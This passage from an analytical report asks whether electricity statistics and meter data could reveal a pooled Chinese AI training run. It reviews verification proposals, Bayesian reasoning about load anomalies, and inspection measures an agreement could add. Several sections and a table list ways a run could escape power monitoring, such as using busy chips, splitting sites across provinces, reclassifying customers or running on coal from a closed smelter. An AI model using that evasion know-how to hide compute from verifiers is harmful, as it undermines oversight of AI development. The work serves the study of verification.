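The 60% rule is hard for a data centre to meet. Dagong warns that one relying on direct supply alone, without coordinated scheduling, might use less than half of its plant's output, because its servers run all night, when solar panels produce nothing. Operators can solve this with batteries or a plant that is small relative to the load. If a 1 GW site takes the minimum 30%, or 2.6 TWh a year, by direct supply, its wind farm could produce between 2.6 and 4.4 TWh under the rule. At the equivalent of 2,400 hours a year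 at full output, that is between 1.1 and 1.8 GW of wind.

The grid company would still deliver the other 70%, an average of 0.7 GW. Someone who read only the meter at the boundary would underestimate the site's average demand by almost a third. They also wouldn't see the flat line that marks a training run, because the reading might drop close to zero in a strong wind and would climb back to a gigawatt on a calm night. But the 2025 notice also requires separate meters on generation, on-site use and storage, and anyone with those readings could combine them to recover the flat line.

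Off-grid power should appear in the monthly statistics. The statistics bureau's form covers all consuming units, and the planning commission treats self-generated electricity as part of national consumption, judging by a brief English summary in gmt8press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). The weak point is collection, because grid companies compile the returns and have to get the off-grid figure from someone else's meter. The daily dispatch figures under the 2018 rules would have left off-grid power out.

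An undeclared 1 GW power plant would be hard to find by subtracting reported generation from consumption. In October the country used 870.9 TWh, while the larger power producers that the statistics bureau surveys generated 794.0 TWh. The difference of 77 TWh is an average of 103 GW, about a hundred times the output of such a plant, and much of it presumably comes from rooftop panels and other small plants. The two series also moved in opposite directions, as surveyed generation fell 2.1% from a year earlier and consumption rose 1.6%.

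Some projects with solar farms do not get power from them directly. Ningxia's 500 MW solar plant for computing feeds the public grid, so the data centres there still take all their power through ordinary meters.

Pooled chips could be harder to detect when several users share a power project. If three chip owners in one district drew on the same wind farm, the grid company's boundary meter might record them as one customer. The combined reading would be equally consistent with the companies sharing the wind farm to save money on electricity and with their chips training one model together.

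Direct supply leaves other visible evidence. Provincial officials approve each project, few of the projects are for computing, and a gigawatt of wind turbines is too large to hide. The size of the wind farm also gives a rough lower limit on the load, since the developer needs a user large enough to take 60% of the output.

A site could also leave the grid completely, but doing so on wind and solar alone would be very hard. To run a 1 GW site through three calm, overcast days, the owner would need 72 GWh of storage, about a sixth of the 435 GWh that China had at the end of September. Coal is more practical, because many Chinese aluminium smelters already have their own power stations, and if a smelter closed, its power station could supply a large cluster. At about 0.3 kg of standard coal per kWh, a 1 GW load needs some 7,200 tonnes a day. Satellite images could show the smoke and coal deliveries,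 but both would look the same as before the smelter closed. The clearest public sign would be the loss of the smelter's aluminium output.

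## How far an electricity anomaly should change a judgement

Suppose an analyst finds that a hub city's electricity use has jumped by a gigawatt within a few months because of internet data services, not smelting. How much this should raise the probability of a pooled training run depends on how often such jumps happen without one. Researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements have mostly worked on the narrower problem of whether analysts can use power data to find an AI site at all.

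### What verification researchers expect from power data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) takes an early and fairly hopeful view of energy monitoring. It lists the method among the *national technical means*, an arms control term for methods a country can use without the other side's permission. An intelligence agency would steal grid data or measure activity on the grid with its own devices, then roughly estimate a site's computing from its energy use. As precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported GDP growth with its energy consumption and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth.

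The precedent is weaker than it looks because those economists could treat electricity as the more reliable of two official figures, whereas a government hiding a pooled run would have most reason to withhold the electricity figure. Energy use also converts only loosely to computing, as the single-chip measurements in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* showed. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse readings may catch only large violations, and that an operator could disguise a data centre's consumption or put the data centre inside a power plant.

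Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, mainly because they assume a tougher opponent, a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. Such a state could split its training among sites of 5,000 H100s. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, which they consider too little to help anyone find a secret data centre. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. They still list power grid analysis as a job for intelligence agencies, and think a search for data centres might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

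*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using power readings mostly at sites that a country has already declared. Sensors near the chips would help inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. The paper rates a cruder method, which uses a site's overall power draw to tell AI development from deployment, as only a supplement because the readings carry too little detail. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and this is one of three that do not use power monitoring to look for hidden sites.

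*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, falls somewhere in between. They judge that a search works fairly well for sites of about 10 MW and above, if nobody is hiding them. Even then, the size of a load doesn't show that it comes from AI chips, and a 100 kW load doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone.

The 10 MW threshold is based more on satellite images than on electricity data. At that size an AI site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of those below. Power monitoring mainly complements the images. It may expose a data centre that looks like a warehouse but draws far more power than one, while images may still show the cooling equipment of a site that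 generates its own power. But power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and the feasibility estimates differ most on this point. Wasil and colleagues assume that espionage could replace cooperation, which the public has no good way to check.

In China, getting the grid company's cooperation would be a bigger obstacle to detection than the size of the loads. On the Ascend chips assumed earlier, a pool of 500,000 H100-equivalents split among 20 sites would draw about 47 MW at each. Even split among 100 sites of 5,000, it would draw about 9.4 MW at each, about 50% more than Scher and Thiergart's figure. A grid company would have little trouble detecting loads of that size, but the state running the pool would also own the grid company.

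All four works also address a somewhat different offence, either having an undeclared data centre or breaking a rule at a declared one. The sites in a pooled run could be well known. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it".

### Bayes' rule in odds form

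Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The easiest version uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if there is a pooled run})}{P(\text{evidence if there is none})}.$$

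The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing an electricity anomaly if concentrated AI training is taking place, divided by the probability of seeing it if not. An anomaly that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a judgement, however striking it looks.

All the probabilities in the rest of this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. Take a starting probability, or *prior*, of 5% that China carries out a pooled run in a given year. The analyst watches the ten data centre clusters of the East Data West Computing plan for a sudden rise of about 1 GW in one city. If ordinary commercial building gives each cluster a 5% chance of such a rise in a year, the chance that at least one of them has one is

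$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Suppose the chance of seeing the rise is 40% without a pooled run and 80% with one at a new site. The 80% allows for the site being elsewhere or the grid company counting it in another category. The rise is then twice as likely with a pooled run as without one, so the odds of a pooled run go from 1/19 to 2/19, and its probability goes from 5% to 9.5%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such years, 50 would have a pooled run and 950 would not. The analyst would see a rise in 40 of the 50, and in 380 of the 950 because of ordinary data centres. So 40 of the 420 rises, or 9.5%, would occur in years with a pooled run.

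The calculation so far assumes that the state builds a new site. If three out of four pooled runs would instead take over busy chips, which adds almost no load, those runs would coincide with a rise only as often as chance allows, 40% of the time. The overall chance of a rise under pooling is then

$$0.25 \times 80\% + 0.75 \times 40\% = 50\%.$$

The ratio falls to 50/40, or 1.25, and the probability after a rise is only 6.2%.

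The absence of a rise is also evidence. If every pooled run used a new site, a year without a rise would be a third as likely with a pooled run (20%) as without one (60%), and the probability of a pooled run would fall from 5% to 1.7%. But if three out of four pooled runs used chips that were already in use, the figures would be 50% and 60%, and the probability would fall only to 4.2%. How much a quiet grid should reassure an analyst therefore depends on an assumption about how the state would pool its chips.

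### Commercial building and the likelihood ratio

How often rises occur without a pooled run limits how much the analyst can learn from one. If they occur in 40% of years without a pooled run, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2.5, because the probability of a rise during a pooled run can't exceed 100%. If the analyst starts with a 5% probability of a pooled run, even a rise that was certain under pooling would bring it to just 11.6%. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 19, so the evidence would have to be something that occurs in at most about one year in 19 when there is no pooled run.

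Gigawatt jumps are probably not that rare, because commercial developers are putting similar sites in the same cities for the same cheap power. In Ulanqab alone, Envision, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud arm all have projects of about a gigawatt or more. The intelligence firm Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced across China (Erwin, 2025, *New report details China’s push to dominate artificial intelligence*). If building sped up until each cluster had a 10% chance of a gigawatt jump in a year, the 40% would become 65%. Even if pooling were certain to produce a jump, seeing one could then raise the probability of pooling to no more than 7.5%.

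Analysts will also disagree about the prior probability of concentrated training. Someone who thinks Beijing has already decided to pool China's chips might start from 20%, and someone who thinks companies would resist might start from 1%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (no rise, new site expected) | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 1.25 (rise, busy chips likely) | 1.2% | 6.2% | 24% |
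| 2 (rise, new site expected) | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 20 (much rarer evidence) | 17% | 51% | 83% |

With a likelihood ratio of 1.25 or 2, an analyst's conclusion depends mostly on their prior. Two analysts who started at 1% and 20% would still differ by a factor of more than 15 after seeing the same one-gigawatt anomaly.

### False alarms

A new commercial site is the most common false alarm and the hardest to dismiss, since the load is real and lasting. The analyst can look for construction, an operator's announcement, a grid connection or an energy approval. Satellite images help because they don't depend on the operator's account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements at data centres in Ajman and Memphis and found that they did not always agree. Images can show halls, cooling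 equipment and most substations, but not chips or whose job the chips are running.

Reclassified customers can lift the data services figure without any new load, so the analyst should check that the city's total rose too.

Late reporting produces a spike in recorded consumption. Suppose a new 350 MW site opens and statisticians receive its first two months of consumption data along with the third. The third month's figure then contains three months of use, so the site appears to have a load of 1,050 MW. The next monthly figure would clear this up, because the apparent load would drop back to 350 MW.

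A rise that these checks fail to explain is stronger evidence. Suppose the analyst could find ordinary explanations for most rises in years without a pooled run, so that the chance of an *unexplained* one fell from 40% to 5%. A state might well give its new site a commercial owner as cover, so suppose also that half of the rises under pooling would get an innocent explanation. An unexplained rise would then have a 40% chance under pooling and a 5% chance without it. That ratio of 8 would raise the 5% prior to 30%. If three out of four runs used chips that were already busy, the same finding would raise it only to about 13%.

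A rise in electricity use with a good commercial explanation would leave the probability at 5.7%, slightly above the prior. Finding a real company behind the rise does little to rule out a pooled run, because the company could be cover for one.

### Misses

The opposite error is to miss a pooled training run because it causes no anomaly in the usual records. Outsiders have few ways to correct for this, since the grid companies hold most of the records that might help.

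| How the run escapes notice | What the monthly figures show | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes over busy chips | Almost no change | Fast substation readings, or customers losing service |
| It uses sites in several provinces | A small rise in each | Site meters compared by date |
| Its sites count as telecoms, industry or research | No change in data services | The grid companies' customer lists |
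| Its power comes from a plant on site | Part or all of the load is absent | Meters at the plant, or images of it |
| A nearby factory closes | No change in the city's total | Figures by industry |

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these runs but also cause more false alarms. An alarm set at 200 MW would have gone off in Ulanqab in the first half of 2026, when the city's data centre load was about 420 MW higher than a year earlier, and would go off in most years in any fast-growing hub. Each extra false alarm raises the denominator of the fraction and makes the next alarm less informative.

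### Simultaneous changes at several owners' sites

Growth in one city's electricity use is poor evidence of concentrated AI training because one company can cause it. Simultaneous changes in electricity use at sites with different owners are much harder to explain without some kind of coordination.

Suppose an analyst has meter data for three large sites, chosen in advance and with different owners, and one site's load changes from dipping every night to staying flat. If each of the other two has an independent 5% chance of making the same change in any week, the chance that both do so in that week is 0.25%. Suppose the chance under pooling is only 25%, since the pool might leave out one of the sites or its chips might already have been running at a flat load. If both sites do switch that week, the likelihood ratio is 100, which raises a 5% prior for pooling to 84%.

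That number overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if the three sites were independent. A popular new model could send every cloud company's customers online in the same week, a regional price change could move everyone's bulk jobs into the night, and a holiday or heatwave could have a similar effect. If shared causes like these have even a 2% chance of producing the match, which is much larger than the 0.25%, the ratio drops to about 11 and the probability to 37%. Most of the analyst's effort should therefore go into ruling out shared causes rather than measuring the loads more precisely.

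It also matters that the analyst picked the sites beforehand. With the same 5% chance per site, three or more of China's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips would change in the same week about one week in three without any coordination, so someone who scanned them all and reported the three that matched would be reporting noise.

The strongest evidence would combine records that can be wrong for different reasons. The flat loads would start on the same day at sites owned by competing companies. Those companies would cut capacity for their customers that week, with no product launch to explain the cuts. A telecom operator would have opened a very large new link between the sites, which a single training job across them would need. Rapidly sampled substation readings would then show the same drifting training cycle at each site. The matching cycle would add the most evidence, because none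 of the shared causes above could produce it.

The analyst can multiply the ratios of separate findings only if one finding doesn't make another more likely, except by making the pooled run itself more likely. A city's monthly figure, its largest substation's load and the data centres' own meters all measure the same electricity, so a rise in all three counts as one finding. Findings from two sites may also be linked, because sites that seem to have different owners may share one. *How to Catch a GPU* reports Epoch AI figures that include 1.12 million frontier AI chips that Epoch could place in China but couldn't trace to a company.

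Even a perfect match would leave open whether the state had ordered the sites to work together.

### What an agreement could add

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the work into finding evidence that suggests such a facility and then resolving the suspicion. Under the basic safeguards agreements that most states have signed, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has very limited means of resolving suspicions, so it doesn't certify that those states have no undeclared facilities. An additional protocol gives inspectors access to more places. Electricity analysts outside China can find suggestive evidence but can't resolve the suspicion, and an agreement could help them do so in three ways.

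Governments could exchange load curves for each data centre cluster, with readings every 15 minutes and a delay of about a day. This needs little new equipment, because grid companies already record the data. It would show exactly when load rose and rule out late reporting as an explanation. But each curve would combine the load of every owner in the cluster, so it would do little to distinguish growth by one company from growth by a pool of companies.

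Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters may be enough to measure the electricity use of a whole declared data centre, whereas precise readings from each chip might require changes to the servers. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the metered power with the heat the site gives off. They could read the meters' logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA already does, so that nothing left the building without the owner seeing it.

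The readings become useful when inspectors can compare them with the power a site's declared chips should draw. Scher and Thiergart call this power accounting, and an excess would point to undeclared chips. They warn that the method is hard to apply where a site mixes old chips with new. At the IT power figures used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 180 MW as Ascend 910Cs but only 83 MW as Nvidia Blackwell chips. If inspectors knew a site's declared computing power but not its chip types, the 97 MW difference could power another 117,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwells undetected. Inspectors would therefore need a list of the actual chips.

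Scher and Thiergart also suggest letting an inspector review the code once while recording the power draw of an approved job. After that, the inspector would check only that the draw still matched the recording. To detect pooling, the agreement would also have to require each site to declare whose job it was running. Meters that took at least two readings a second could then expose two sites that had declared separate jobs but whose training cycles drifted together.

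A right of access to the grid companies would oblige them to cooperate, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider necessary. Inspectors could ask for a list of every customer above 10 MW, whatever its industry category, and for the past readings of any site they named. That would address cases where a training run is missed because of how a site is classified or because the run is split among provinces. State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power would all have to take part, and Beijing would have to authorise it, since an employee who handed over such data now could face prosecution. Inspectors would still rely on the state's files, so they would want to check some of them against readings from meters of their own.

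Access also gives better options for responding to a weak signal. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and escalating through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of some or all of the chips. A 9.5% probability is easily enough to justify putting a question to a standing commission, but far too low to justify a shutdown.

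Without an agreement, some strategists expect the United States and China to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give the other side dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Under the illustrative figures, if a government attacked whenever a gigawatt appeared in a hub city, more than nine in ten of its attacks would come in a year with no pooled run.

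An agreement to exchange load data would also make withholding it stronger evidence. The Chinese government now routinely withholds site-level load data, so a refusal to supply it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers can presume a violation when a party refuses checks it has agreed to, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Once both governments had been exchanging load curves for a few years, an interruption would be rare, and probably stronger evidence than any gigawatt rise in the monthly tables.
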